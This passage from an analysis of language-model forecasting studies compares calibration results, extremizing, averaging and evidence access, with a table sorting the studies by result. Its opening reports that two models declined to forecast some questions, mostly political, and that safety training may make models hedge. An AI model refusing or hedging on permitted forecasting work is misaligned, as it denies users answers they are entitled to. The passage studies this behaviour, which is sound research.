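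GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to forecast some questions, mostly about politics. Wang and colleagues scored each model on the questions it answered, which is sensible for measuring accuracy but leaves out some of the sensitive questions where any hedging caused by safety training should be easiest to find. These two models could therefore look less cautious than they are.

Wang and colleagues also identified three kinds of failure, all of them errors in handling evidence. The models gave unofficial reports more weight than newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Hedging can't produce that result, because a forecast on the right side of 50% always beats 50%. Like FutureSearch's audit, this analysis looked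 for the causes of bad forecasts, and such a search will mostly miss hedging.

### Why the results disagree

The table sorts the results by direction. It includes the system from Bridgewater, which gained from extremizing, and GPT-5.1, which didn't.

| Result | Models and study | Questions and information | Forecasts scored | Where the error was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | o3, in Bridgewater's system | ForecastBench; own searches, some market prices | Ten runs combined | Gains from extremizing on both sides of 50% |
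| Underconfident | Four assistants, Ding and colleagues | World Cup; own searches, betting odds available | Single | Favorites; the odds had the same error |
| Underconfident | Two Claude Sonnets with the script prompt, Lu | Metaculus; news summaries | Five runs combined | Likely events |
| Calibrated | Current models, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | Live market questions | Varied | Weak close to resolution |
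| Calibrated below 10%, overconfident above | Most of 12 models with the direct prompt, Lu | Metaculus; news summaries | Five runs combined | Likely events |
| Overconfident | Five models, Nel | Kalshi; no news | Single | Both ends for Opus 4.5; inflated for the others by the mix-up |
| Direction unknown | GPT-5.1 | ForecastBench; own searches, market sites blocked | Single | Extremizing by √3 made it worse |
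| Direction unknown | GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and others, Wang and colleagues | FABench; own searches, prices hidden | Single | ECE has no direction |

Access to evidence probably explains more of the disagreement than the age of the models does. A model that responds too weakly to the strength of its evidence might give 15% to unlikely events whether or not it has read the news. That forecast would be overconfident if the right figure without news were 35%, and a hedge if a decisive article in the prompt lowered the right figure to 2%. Nel's study would detect only the overconfidence, and questions like the one about McCarthy would reveal only the hedging. In a set that mixed both kinds of question, the two errors could offset each other and make the model look calibrated.

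Averaging tends to make forecasts more underconfident, so Bridgewater's result with o3 doesn't contradict overconfidence in single forecasts from other models. But averaging doesn't explain all the differences between these results, because Lu also combined several answers and still found overconfidence at the high end, while the single World Cup forecasts were underconfident.

How much a model appears to hedge also depends on the questions chosen. Football results, share prices and political deadlines differ in how often they justify a near-certain forecast, and a single month in which markets rise or favorites win unusually often can make a calibrated forecaster look too cautious.

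The studies also measured different things. Nel's figures mix probabilities of Yes with confidence in an answer, and Ding and colleagues' calibration figures cover only the most likely of three outcomes. Neither set of figures can be compared directly with a reliability diagram for yes-or-no forecasts. o3 is the only model that both Lu and the Bridgewater team tested, but they used different questions, prompts and news sources, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their results came from averaging.
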